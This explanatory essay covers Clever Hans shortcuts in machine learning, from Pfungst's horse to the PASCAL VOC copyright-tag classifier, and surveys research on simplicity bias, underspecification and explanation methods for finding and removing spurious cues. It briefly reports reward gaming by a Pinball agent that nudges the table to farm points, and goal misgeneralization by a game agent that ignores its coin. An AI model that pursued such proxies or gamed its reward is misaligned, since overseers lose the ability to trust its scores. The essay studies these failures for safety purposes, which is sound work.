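# What Clever Hans shortcuts show about hidden concept substitution in advanced AI

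## The counting horse, the photo classifier and the question they raise

A Clever Hans predictor is a machine-learning model that gives right answers by using a cue unrelated to its task. The name comes from a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic in 1904. The best-known machine example is an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a line of copyright text in the corner of the photograph. Such cases interest people who work on AI safety because a record of right answers is often the main reason for trusting a system, and in both cases the right answers depended at least partly on an unrelated cue.

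The intended concept is what the designers want a model's decisions to depend on, such as whether a photograph shows a horse. A proxy is something else that agrees with the intended concept on the data seen so far. Some proxies are spurious cues, which are input features that predict the label in the data but have no meaningful connection to the task. Concept substitution occurs when a model's decisions follow a proxy while observers believe they follow the intended concept. If the makers of a spam filter know that it only counts exclamation marks, the filter uses a proxy, but there is no concept substitution because nobody is mistaken about it.

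### How Pfungst exposed the horse

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, and answered questions by tapping with his right forefoot. He seemed to add, read, spell, name the day of the week for a given date and pick the wrong note out of a chord. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made it hard to believe that von Osten was signalling to him as a circus trainer would. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, reported that it had found no tricks.

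The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested the horse that autumn with Carl Stumpf of the University of Berlin. They compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did (Pfungst, 1911, *Clever Hans*). When Pfungst showed the horse numerals on cards, Hans was right in 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew the answer and 8% of the 49 in which the questioner didn't. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 of these sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the total.

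So the horse depended on people, but nobody yet knew how. Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not, which suggested a visual cue. Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent very slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, von Osten unintentionally jerked his head upward, a movement that was barely visible, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then gave the signal on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and stayed bent until the horse had tapped 14 times, so Hans answered 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind had similar results.

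Stumpf admits in his introduction to the book that he had expected the cue to be something like a faint nasal whisper, and that he could not believe a horse would perceive movements that a circus manager had missed. Von Osten thought that Hans heard his inner speech. Both men were wrong about the cue, but the first experiment still worked because it required only the suspicion that someone in the courtyard was helping the horse. Identifying the cue took much more work, mostly patient observation of a man who kept moving.

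### The horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. For each of twenty kinds of object, a classifier has to decide whether a picture contains one. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, a small line of copyright text at the bottom or bottom left, which was distinctive of that class. Nobody seems to have noticed the tag for most of a decade. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) first reported it, and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) named the case and described it most fully.

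Both papers compare the same two classifiers. The first is a Fisher-vector classifier, which belongs to an older family of methods. It measures the pattern of edges in many small patches of a picture and summarises how those patches differ from 256 typical ones. It does this for the whole picture and again for seven sections of it, then classifies the picture using a weighted sum of the results. Its training photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007. The second is a deep neural network, which learned first from ImageNet, a far larger and more varied collection, and then from the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. The two classifiers therefore learned from different pictures, although the researchers tested both on the 2007 set.

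The Fisher-vector classifier scored 80.45 per cent average precision on horses, and the network scored 81.60 per cent. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks the pictures that contain a horse above those that do not. The network led by about 12 points over all twenty classes and by about 24 on sheep. Judging by the scores alone, the older method seemed to have almost caught up on horses.

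To find out what each classifier was using, the researchers computed attribution maps, also called heatmaps: pictures that score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the model's score for "horse" and passes it backward through the computation. At each step a unit's portion goes to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed, until the whole score lies spread over the pixels. In the basic version the books balance. If f(x) is the model's output for picture x and R_p is the portion that reaches pixel p, then

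Σ_p R_p = f(x).

(The variant that Bach and colleagues preferred for the Fisher-vector classifier gives up exact balance in return for numerical stability.)

The two maps of the same horse photograph had little in common. The network's map was bright on the horse and its rider. The Fisher-vector map had almost all of its brightness in the bottom left corner, where the researchers found the tag when they looked closely. This photograph was not an exception, because averaging the Fisher-vector maps over many horse photographs gave the same bright corner.

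A map like this is a reason to suspect a cue, but researchers dispute how much to trust such maps. Stronger evidence came from input interventions, tests that change, add or remove part of the input and measure whether the output changes. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer labelled it "horse", while the network's output hardly changed. They then pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher-vector classifier had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but with the tag added it answered "horse". The classifier therefore needed the tag to label the horse photograph correctly, and adding the tag was enough to make it mislabel the car picture. Pasting in the tag was the same kind of test as Pfungst's deliberate nod.

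The Fisher-vector classifier also used cues other than the tag, which was missing from four fifths of the horse photographs. A large part of these untagged photographs came from riding tournaments, and there the classifier used hurdles and other surroundings. Sorting the maps into groups by computer showed that on some pictures it did use the horse and rider. The classifier also relied on surroundings for boats, which it recognised mainly by the water below them. This cue is less obviously spurious, because water does have something to do with boats. But the classifier labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane", while the network still used the outline of the wreck as evidence for a boat.

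To explain why the network did better, Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that dividing a picture into sections made it easy for the older method to give weight to one corner, and that PASCAL VOC 2007 was small and not very diverse. The network had already learned visual features from ImageNet, whose labels include "zebra" and "sorrel", a type of horse. Bach and colleagues had put more emphasis on the network's greater predictive power, which they thought meant it did not need context. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, because the two classifiers differed in both design and training data. It is also weak evidence that deep networks in general avoid spurious cues, and the same sorting of maps exposed a shortcut in how this network recognised aeroplanes.

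### Why accuracy cannot reveal a substitution

The near tie on horses was no freak of this benchmark. Take any two rules for labelling pictures, f and g, and let d be the share of the test pictures on which they give different answers. On all the other pictures the rules are right together or wrong together, so those pictures add the same amount to both scores. Only the contested share can separate them. Even if f is right on every contested picture and g wrong on every one, the gap comes to no more than d:

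|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ d.

Now let f follow the intended concept and g a proxy. If horse and tag part company on only 2% of the test pictures, a model that follows the tag will score within two points of a model that follows the horse. The inequality does not run the other way, either. Two rules can have identical accuracy and disagree on a great many pictures, provided that each is right on half of the contested ones. So a small gap in accuracy is no evidence that two models use the same rule, on the test pictures or anywhere else. (Average precision grades a ranking and not a set of yes-or-no answers, so the inequality does not apply to the PASCAL scores as it stands. The difficulty is the same, though, because a classifier that ranks tagged pictures first will have ranked a good many horses first.)

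Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, half of them with a horse. Of the 500 horse photographs, 490 carry a tag, and so do 10 of the other 500. A classifier that answers "horse" whenever it finds a tag is right on 490 photographs in each group, so it scores 98%. A classifier that uses the animal's shape might also score 98% if it fails on 20 dark or blurred photographs. Nobody could tell from the scores alone which classifier relies on the tag.

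The correlation disappears in the next 1,000 photographs. Half of them again show a horse, but they come from an agency that prints its tag on every second picture, whatever the picture shows. The tag rule is now right on 250 of the horse photographs and 250 of the others, so it scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The other classifier stays at about 98%, if the new pictures are no darker or blurrier than the old ones. This kind of change between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift. The shift only revealed a substitution that was already complete, and by then people may have been relying on the model for some time.

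More test pictures of the same kind would not have helped, since d stays the same however many one collects. Setting some pictures aside for testing, the usual precaution against a model that has memorised its training data, does not help either, because in PASCAL VOC 2007 the tag was on about a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test portions. One needs pictures that contain the horse or the tag but not both, and a person must already have some idea that the tag matters to look for them. Pfungst did not have to guess the cue. He kept the answer from everyone present, which removed any signal a knowing questioner might give, and the score collapsed before he had learned what the cue was. His method depended on knowing where help could come from, and it is not obvious what the equivalent would be for a classifier that receives every cue in the same grid of pixels.

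### From labels to goals

The head jerk and the source tag are both nameable cues, which a person can describe in words once someone has pointed them out. The horse and the classifier also did very little with their mistakes, since the horse only tapped and the classifier only attached a label. Much of the present worry about AI concerns agents, which take a series of actions in pursuit of something. When an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training, this is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded in training for reaching a coin but later ran skilfully to the end of the level and mostly ignored the coin. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires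 only that the agent's behaviour fit the wrong goal while it remains able to achieve the right one. The agent need not have any inner representation of the wrong goal or desire to pursue it.

These agents resemble the horse-photo classifier, and Langosco and colleagues themselves compare them with classifiers that use unreliable features. People draw different conclusions from the resemblance. Some take the tag as a warning, because it went unnoticed in a widely used benchmark for years and there may be others like it. Some are reassured that a general-purpose method found a cue no one had been looking for. Others doubt that a classifier with a bad feature has much to do with an agent that has a bad goal. All of them are reasoning from cases in which the cue was something a person could see and describe. What can we infer from such cases about systems far more capable than a horse or a photo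 classifier, whose proxies a person may not be able to see or describe?

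## The view that known shortcuts warn of substitutions not yet found

People who take the copyright tag as a warning expect that cues harder to see than a line of text may remain undiscovered. Much of the support for this view comes from research on shortcut learning, in which a model learns a rule that works on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call it a common characteristic of learning systems, including animals, and "most deceptive when gone unnoticed". In one of their examples, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle colours, which rats can barely do, but they were smelling the paint. In *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the paper published in The Gradient, three of the same researchers predict that as models get better, they "will learn to exploit ever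 subtler shortcuts".

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have a related worry. In a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra describes training as a search for a program that does a task well, and says we usually know very little about how the resulting program works internally. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) extends the worry to goals, arguing that differences between training and later use could make misaligned goals hard to address during training.

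Put together, their reasoning has four premises:

1. Training rewards any rule that fits the training data, whether or not it is the intended one.
2. Networks tend to learn simpler rules first, and a proxy is often simpler than the intended concept.
3. Good scores on data of the same kind do not show which rule a model has learned.
4. The substitutions we know about are mostly the ones that were easy to find.

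On this view, there are probably substitutions nobody has found, and cues people cannot name are more common among these than among the known cases.

### Many rules fit the same data

Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in four nested levels. The outermost holds every possible rule, most of them useless. The second holds the rules that fit the training data, including those that only memorise it. The third holds the rules that also work on fresh data of the same kind. These include shortcuts, which fail when the kind of data changes. The innermost holds the intended rule, which still works after such a change.

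Their toy example is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures marked shape as the right rule, though most people would use it without considering the others. The network learned location, and it did no better than guessing when location no longer matched the shape.

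*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) similarly claims that when a language model learns only by predicting existing text, a shortcut and the causal rule that people want receive the same training signal. This can hold only where both rules predict the text equally well, and a large body of text may contain many passages where their predictions differ.

### Why networks learn the simpler rule

Experiments on simplicity bias, the tendency of training to produce simple rules, suggest that training is often less likely to produce the intended rule than a random choice among the rules that fit the data would be. Researchers had mostly seen this bias as a benefit, because it helps explain why networks do more than memorise. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed that it can also do harm. They joined pairs of small pictures, so that every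 example in one class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and every example in the other combined a 1 with a truck. A network could reach 95.4% accuracy using the photographs alone, and four standard image networks trained on the joined pictures reached 100%. The accuracy of these four networks fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the digits among the test pictures, but did not change when they shuffled the photographs.

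The same team also built artificial data in which they measured a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces needed in a boundary that separates the classes as well as possible using that cue alone. When one cue needed a single straight piece and 249 others needed more, the networks used only the simple one, although every cue predicted the label perfectly. The researchers then made the simple cue noisy, so that a rule based on it could be right only 95% of the time. The networks still used it and scored about 95%. With the simple cue removed, they learned the complicated ones and scored 100%. The networks therefore favored the simple cue even when the others would have made them more accurate.

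LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove how this can happen in a two-layer network. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the first two numbers differ:

y = −x₁x₂.

Neither number says anything about the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number, x₃, is a spurious cue that equals the label in all but a small share λ of the examples, and the network can use it directly. Early in training the weights on x₃ grow exponentially. Soon the network classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin. Such examples contribute little to further corrections, so the weights that would combine x₁ and x₂ hardly grow. If λ shrinks fast enough as d increases, then with high probability

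accuracy where x₃ agrees with the label ≥ 1 − d^(−C),

accuracy where x₃ disagrees with the label ≤ d^(−C),

for some large constant C. The network is almost always wrong on the exceptions, even after seeing enough examples to learn the true rule if the cue had been absent. The proof requires exceptions to be very rare. When λ stays fixed, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule too, but keeps the shortcut alongside it.

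Other recent experiments find a related bias in what networks learn. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), networks learn from a few coarse components of a picture even though the many fine ones predict better. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that networks first use the features that vary most across the raw data, which are often colour or background. Researchers disagree about what causes this bias. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports the prevailing view that it comes from a network's architecture or from the way training adjusts its weights. But one group finds the bias in networks with random weights and attributes it to the activation functions. If that group is right, a better training algorithm may not remove it.

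None of this establishes that the proxies in real systems are simpler than the intended concepts. Shah and colleagues offer that as a hypothesis. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier experiments relied on partly artificial pictures because there is no general, rigorous definition of a "feature". *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualifies the result with digits and photographs. It finds that the strongest components of what networks learn from this kind of picture do respond to the photographs. A network may therefore have learned something about the intended concept without using it in its answers.

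### Do simple cues stay hidden?

Another possible objection to the argument is that if networks pick up simple cues, people should be able to spot most of them, as they eventually spotted the tag, and few would stay hidden. But a cue that is simple for a network may not be simple for a person. Geirhos and colleagues mention that networks use fine patterns in pictures that are almost invisible to the human eye.

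More training data can also make complicated cues worth learning. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a way of compressing data. Their idealised learner picks the rule p that minimises

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. With few examples the length of the description matters most. With many, a small improvement on each example pays for a long description. A complex rule overtakes a simple one at

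N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

Suppose a learner classifies handwritten digits using whichever rule takes the fewest bits in total. A rule based on the digits' colour takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.3 extra bits per example. A rule based on their shape, the intended concept, takes 1,000 bits, plus 0.1 per example. A third rule adds a long catalogue of watermarks that reveal where each picture came from; it takes 5,000 bits and no extra bits per example. With these invented numbers, the learner uses colour below 4,500 examples, shape between 4,500 and 40,000, and the watermark rule above 40,000. With enough data, then, it goes back to using a proxy, and a much more intricate one than colour.

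Marty and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with watermarks and measured how many examples it took for the networks to switch cues. The measured switching points correlated at 0.976 with those the theory predicted. The agreement is strong, but it comes from a single toy benchmark. The theory also assumes that each rule uses separate features, whereas real networks blend them. Still, the theory gives a concrete mechanism for ever subtler shortcuts. It also gives some reason for optimism about large models, because a network that has already learned from varied data may need fewer extra bits to describe the intended rule, and so may reach it sooner.

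### Equal scores from different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that even models produced by the same training process can score about equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. A training process is underspecified if it can return many models with about the same held-out score.

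Underspecification is a separate problem from a spurious cue that improves the score. As an example of such a cue, D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks carry information about the doctors' judgement that may not otherwise be in the picture, so one would expect every good model trained on those pictures to use them. In an underspecified process, the intended rule could score as well as the shortcut, and chance differences in training can decide which one the model learns.

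To look for such accidents, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the arbitrary choices in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of which copies would be most accurate on corrupted ones. The accuracy of 30 copies of a larger network, first trained on about 300 million pictures, also varied much more on some corrupted pictures than on ordinary ones.

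The team found something similar in BERT, an early language model. They made 100 versions that rated how alike two sentences are, and all of them matched human ratings about equally well. The team then tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, so some relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.

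Simplicity bias alone does not fully explain these results, since it should make copies trained on the same data fail in the same way. Perhaps simplicity limits what a network is likely to learn, and chance determines the rest. A clean result for one copy is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if both have the same score.

### What the record of known cases can reveal

Most known shortcuts are things people can name, such as a tag, a patch of grass, or a hospital's marker on an X-ray. People find a cue more easily if they can recognise it, so the known cases are a skewed sample and don't show that most shortcuts can be named.

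Suppose the models now in use contain 100 substitutions, and people find half of the nameable ones and 2% of the others. The table compares two possible worlds, and all of its numbers are invented.

| | 60 nameable, 40 not | 10 nameable, 90 not |
|---|---|---|
| Nameable cases found | 30 | 5 |
| Other cases found, on average | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Nameable share of known cases | 97% | 74% |
| Nameable share of cases still hidden | 43% | 5% |

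In the second world nine substitutions in ten are not nameable, yet about three quarters of the known cases still are. The general rule is easiest to see in odds. If people find nameable cues at rate a and the others at rate b, then

odds in the record = true odds × (a / b).

Here a / b is 25, so true odds of 10 to 90 become 250 to 90 in the record. Dividing the recorded odds by a / b would recover the true mix, but nobody knows a / b for real models, because measuring b requires knowing about the cases that people missed.

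If people find each case independently, the chance of finding none of the 40 unnameable cues in the first world is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. The chance of finding none of the 90 in the second world is 0.98⁹⁰, or about 16%. A record containing only nameable cues would therefore still favour the first world by a little less than three to one, though this is weak evidence for such an important difference.

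The same arithmetic limits the warning, because a world with 100 nameable substitutions and no others would also produce a record full of nameable cues. The selection argument removes one reason for comfort, but it doesn't show how many unnameable substitutions there are. At least a few exist, since there are real cases of cues that experts cannot name.

### What would count against the warning

Critics can object that the argument is unfalsifiable and so should not persuade anyone. Its defenders can count each new shortcut as confirmation, and if a search finds nothing, they can say that the remaining shortcuts are too well hidden.

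Defenders can reply by saying in advance what would change their minds. D'Amour and colleagues ask developers to write down the behaviour they expect from a model as a "contract", which can then be proved false by a stress test, meaning an evaluation on specially designed inputs. Defenders can state the premises of the warning in the same testable way. If copies of large models trained with different seeds behaved alike across many kinds of distribution shift, underspecification would be a smaller problem than it was in 2020. If large pretrained models regularly followed the intended concept when a simpler cue suggested a different answer, the argument from simplicity bias would be much weaker.

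Researchers can test the selection argument more directly by training models to use cues of both kinds and asking people who don't know the cues to find them. This would measure the rates a and b. If the two rates were about equal, known cases would be a fair sample and the arithmetic above would no longer support the warning. The planted cues would have to resemble those that arise in ordinary training, which is hard to guarantee.

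Failures in use provide another check. When a proxy stops matching the intended concept, a model's performance drops, as Hans's did, whether or not anyone can name the cue. If investigators eventually traced nearly all such failures to cues they could name, that would be good evidence that unnameable cues are rare. A growing number of failures that nobody could explain would be evidence against this, though some of them would have causes other than substitution. Failures cannot reveal a proxy that has so far matched the intended concept. Defenders of the warning have to say what sort of change would end the match, because a proxy that matched the concept in every situation the model would ever encounter would do no harm.

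## The view that explanation methods can catch substitutions nobody suspected

The copyright tag also supports a more hopeful view, because researchers found it through attribution maps before anyone had suspected it. Several of them, including Sebastian Lapuschkin, Wojciech Samek, Klaus-Robert Müller and Grégoire Montavon, went on to build tools that could make such discoveries routine.

Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that nobody can test every possible variation of an input. But a cue can change a model's answer only by passing through the model's computation, so a method that traces the computation back from the answer should reach the cue even if nobody suspected it. Lapuschkin and colleagues add that explanations can help people detect erratic behaviour even when those people know too little about the subject to understand the explanations. If that is right, people may find unfamiliar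 cues at a rate closer to that for familiar ones, and the record of known cases may be less skewed than the warning implies.

### How relevance propagation divides up an answer

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse maps, applies one rule at every layer on its way back from the output:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j.

Here R_j is the share of the output already assigned to unit j, and z_ij is unit i's contribution to unit j, typically i's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. The fractions for each unit j add up to 1, so the input scores sum to the output, as the conservation rule requires.

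A toy horse detector has three inputs, for the outline of an animal, a tag and a meadow, each equal to 1 when that feature is present. When all three are present, hidden unit A adds the outline to three times the tag and gets 4, and hidden unit B adds the outline to the meadow and gets 2. The output is B plus twice A, or 10. Working backward from the output, the explanation method assigns 8 of the 10 to A and 2 to B. The tag supplied three quarters of A's value, so it gets 6 of A's 8.

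| Input | Share from A | Share from B | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Tag | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Meadow | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Removing the tag from this detector lowers the output by exactly 6 because the detector only adds its inputs. Most networks do more than add. Suppose a network outputs 1 whenever the outline or the tag is present. When both are present, removing either one alone changes nothing, although their scores still have to add up to 1. Conservation guarantees that the scores account for the whole output, but not that each input gets the right share, since even a rule that gave every pixel the same score could satisfy it. Researchers therefore still need to check a map by intervening on the input.

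### From single maps to clusters

Looking at maps one by one can also miss a shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a model relying on a spurious cue can produce sensible maps for all the pictures that lack it. Someone who doesn't know which pictures have the cue would need to examine a great many maps before trusting the model.

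Spectral Relevance Analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts the maps first. It starts by computing a map for every picture of interest and shrinking the maps to a common size, which speeds up the comparison and makes it more stable. It then measures how alike the maps are. A common formula for the similarity of maps h_i and h_j is

s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical maps and falls toward 0 as they differ, at a speed set by σ. These similarities form a network of maps, with strong links between similar ones. If S is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal table holding each map's total similarity to the others, the next step is to calculate the eigenvalues of

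L = I − D⁻¹S.

The eigenvalues indicate how close the network of maps is to splitting into separate groups. Suppose there are four maps in two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.05 between pairs. Excluding each map's similarity to itself, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1.91 and 1.91. Two small values followed by a large gap indicate two clusters. If all four maps were equally alike, the eigenvalues would be 0, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33, and the gap after the first value would indicate a single cluster.

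A large gap suggests that a model has several distinct ways of reaching the same answer. An ordinary clustering program then groups the maps, and a person works out what the maps in each group have in common. The person may have a handful of groups to inspect instead of thousands of maps.

### The padding around the aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this procedure to the Fisher-vector classifier's maps for "horse" and got four clusters. One was for the horse and rider, one was for hurdles and other surroundings, and two were for the source tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. The clustering separated the two tag groups because the bright spot fell in a different place in each, and a person had to recognize that they were the same cue.

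The researchers already knew about the tag, so their better evidence comes from the deep network, which had seemed the sounder of the two classifiers. They had checked its maps for all 20 classes by hand and found nothing like the tag. But the eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had large gaps, and one cluster contained maps that were bright along the edges of the picture. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software had padded the others. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. When the researchers changed the padding method, the network's output changed considerably.

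Here the method found a cue that nobody had suspected, in a place where experts had already looked, but one case is little evidence of how often it succeeds. It also depended on human judgement more than it may seem. The computer could only show that some aeroplane maps resembled one another and differed from the rest. The researchers didn't have to guess the cue in advance, but they did have to notice that the brightness followed the borders, know that the borders were padding, and judge that padding has nothing to do with aeroplanes.

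Clustering has more trouble with cues that overlap in the picture, such as a background texture and an overall colour cast. Delzer and Bender suggest clustering scores from deeper layers of the network, where such features are often easier to separate. But people cannot view those scores as meaningful pictures, so clusters found this way are harder to interpret.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used the same kind of map to examine a network that played the Atari game Pinball better than human players. Late in training, the maps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers. The researchers watched the games and saw that the network moved the ball next to a switch, then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over it indefinitely. On a real machine, a few strong nudges would have ended the turn. The network was maximising its score, as it had been trained to do, so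 whether this counts as concept substitution depends on whether observers thought they were watching skilful play with the flippers.

### Shortcuts in general-purpose models

The models discussed so far learned from labelled examples of a single task. Many newer systems build on foundation models, large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. These often learn from unlabelled or captioned pictures. Any shortcut in a foundation model could pass to everything built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts using BiLRP. This method extends relevance propagation to explain why a model represents two pictures as similar, dividing the similarity score among pairs of regions, one from each picture.

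Their medical example used PubMedCLIP, a model trained on radiology images and their captions. To imitate the early months of the pandemic, when scans of COVID-19 patients were scarce, they combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, all negative, with 535 from a collection on the website GitHub, of which 342 were positive. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over positive and negative scans. On the GitHub scans alone it reached 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative ones. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated positive scans as similar because of text-like annotations on the images. The researchers could have found the uneven accuracy by comparing the two collections, but only if they had known where each scan came from. BiLRP did not require that information. (The test set had just 25 negative GitHub scans, so the 40%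 amounts to about ten mistakes.)

They found related problems in models for everyday photographs. CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, judged two garbage trucks similar partly because both pictures had a logo in the lower left corner. A classifier built on CLIP identified types of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers put the logo on every picture. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, used the truck and lost almost no accuracy. But in photographs of fish, they responded to the people holding the fish and hardly at all to the fish. When the researchers kept only pictures with people in them and balanced the classes, accuracy at identifying fish fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for BarlowTwins.

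Kauffmann and colleagues trace these differences to how each model learns. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle of the picture makes that easy. CLIP learns from captions, which often mention things that text or faces in the picture help to identify, so it learns to attend to both. If this explanation is right, more data of the same kind would not necessarily fix the problem, because the shortcut makes the learning task easier.

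Their factory example comes closest to showing a cue that people could not see. A simple inspection program compared pictures of products such as bottles and pills with pictures of flawless ones, and flagged anything too different. Ordinary relevance maps mostly highlighted the real defects, but part of the score came from the background, for no obvious reason. The researchers then re-expressed each picture as a sum of coarse and fine patterns and computed relevance for the patterns as well as the pixels. The unexplained part came mainly from very fine detail spread over the picture. To test this, they switched to image-shrinking software that smooths the pictures properly, which improves their quality. The share of defects that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%, and its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

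No one would have found that cue by looking for an object in the picture. But the researchers could describe it once they thought to explain the program in terms of fine and coarse patterns. If they had explained it only in terms of pixels, they would have known that something was wrong with the background but not what it was.

Some of the same researchers had tried to measure such problems earlier. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, defined a Clever Hans score:

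score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy.

Explanation accuracy is how closely a model's explanation map matches a drawing of the defect's actual location. One deep network detected faulty toothbrushes with an accuracy of 96.4 out of 100, but its Clever Hans score was high, at 76.0, meaning its maps barely matched the defects. It also scored high on zippers, where it relied mostly on the boundary between the fabric and the white background. The score makes shortcuts easy to rank without anyone naming them, but someone has to mark the correct evidence in advance.

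### Removing a shortcut

Finding a cue is more useful if people can then make the model stop using it. Kauffmann and colleagues could do this with simple repairs because the maps had already shown what to remove. They repaired CLIP by deleting the features in an early layer that responded most to text, which brought accuracy on the trucks with logos back up from 80.5% to 85.0%. For the inspection program, they slightly blurred the input pictures, which raised its F1 score under the new shrinking software from 0.80 to 0.93.

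Anders, Weber and colleagues had developed a more general approach in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019). They scaled up Spectral Relevance Analysis to search for artifacts in ImageNet, in a collection of faces and in a collection of skin-lesion pictures, then used what they found to correct the models. Their family of repairs, Class Artifact Compensation, starts with two groups of pictures from the same class, one with the cue and one without. The difference between the groups gives a direction v in the network's internal activations that represents the cue. One version, called P-ClArC, adds a layer that replaces each activation a with

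a − v(v·a) + v(v·z),

where v has length 1 and z is the average activation for pictures without the cue. If a is (3, 5), z is (2, 1) and the cue lies along the second axis, the result is (3, 1). The network keeps the first number and gets a typical cue-free value for the second. The added layer changes every picture, however, including those without the cue. If the direction for the cue overlaps with the direction for the intended concept, the repair damages both. A later version, RR-ClArC, retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to v.

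These repairs require someone to know which pictures contain the cue. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method meant to work without that knowledge, called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). A generative model makes a small, realistic change to each picture that changes the classifier's answer. A teacher, who may be a human expert, then says whether the correct answer has changed too. Suppose a classifier uses a copyright tag to decide whether a person is smiling. The altered picture may show the same serious face with a bolder tag. The teacher says the person still isn't smiling, and the picture goes into the training data with the label "not smiling". After enough such pictures, the tag no longer predicts the label.

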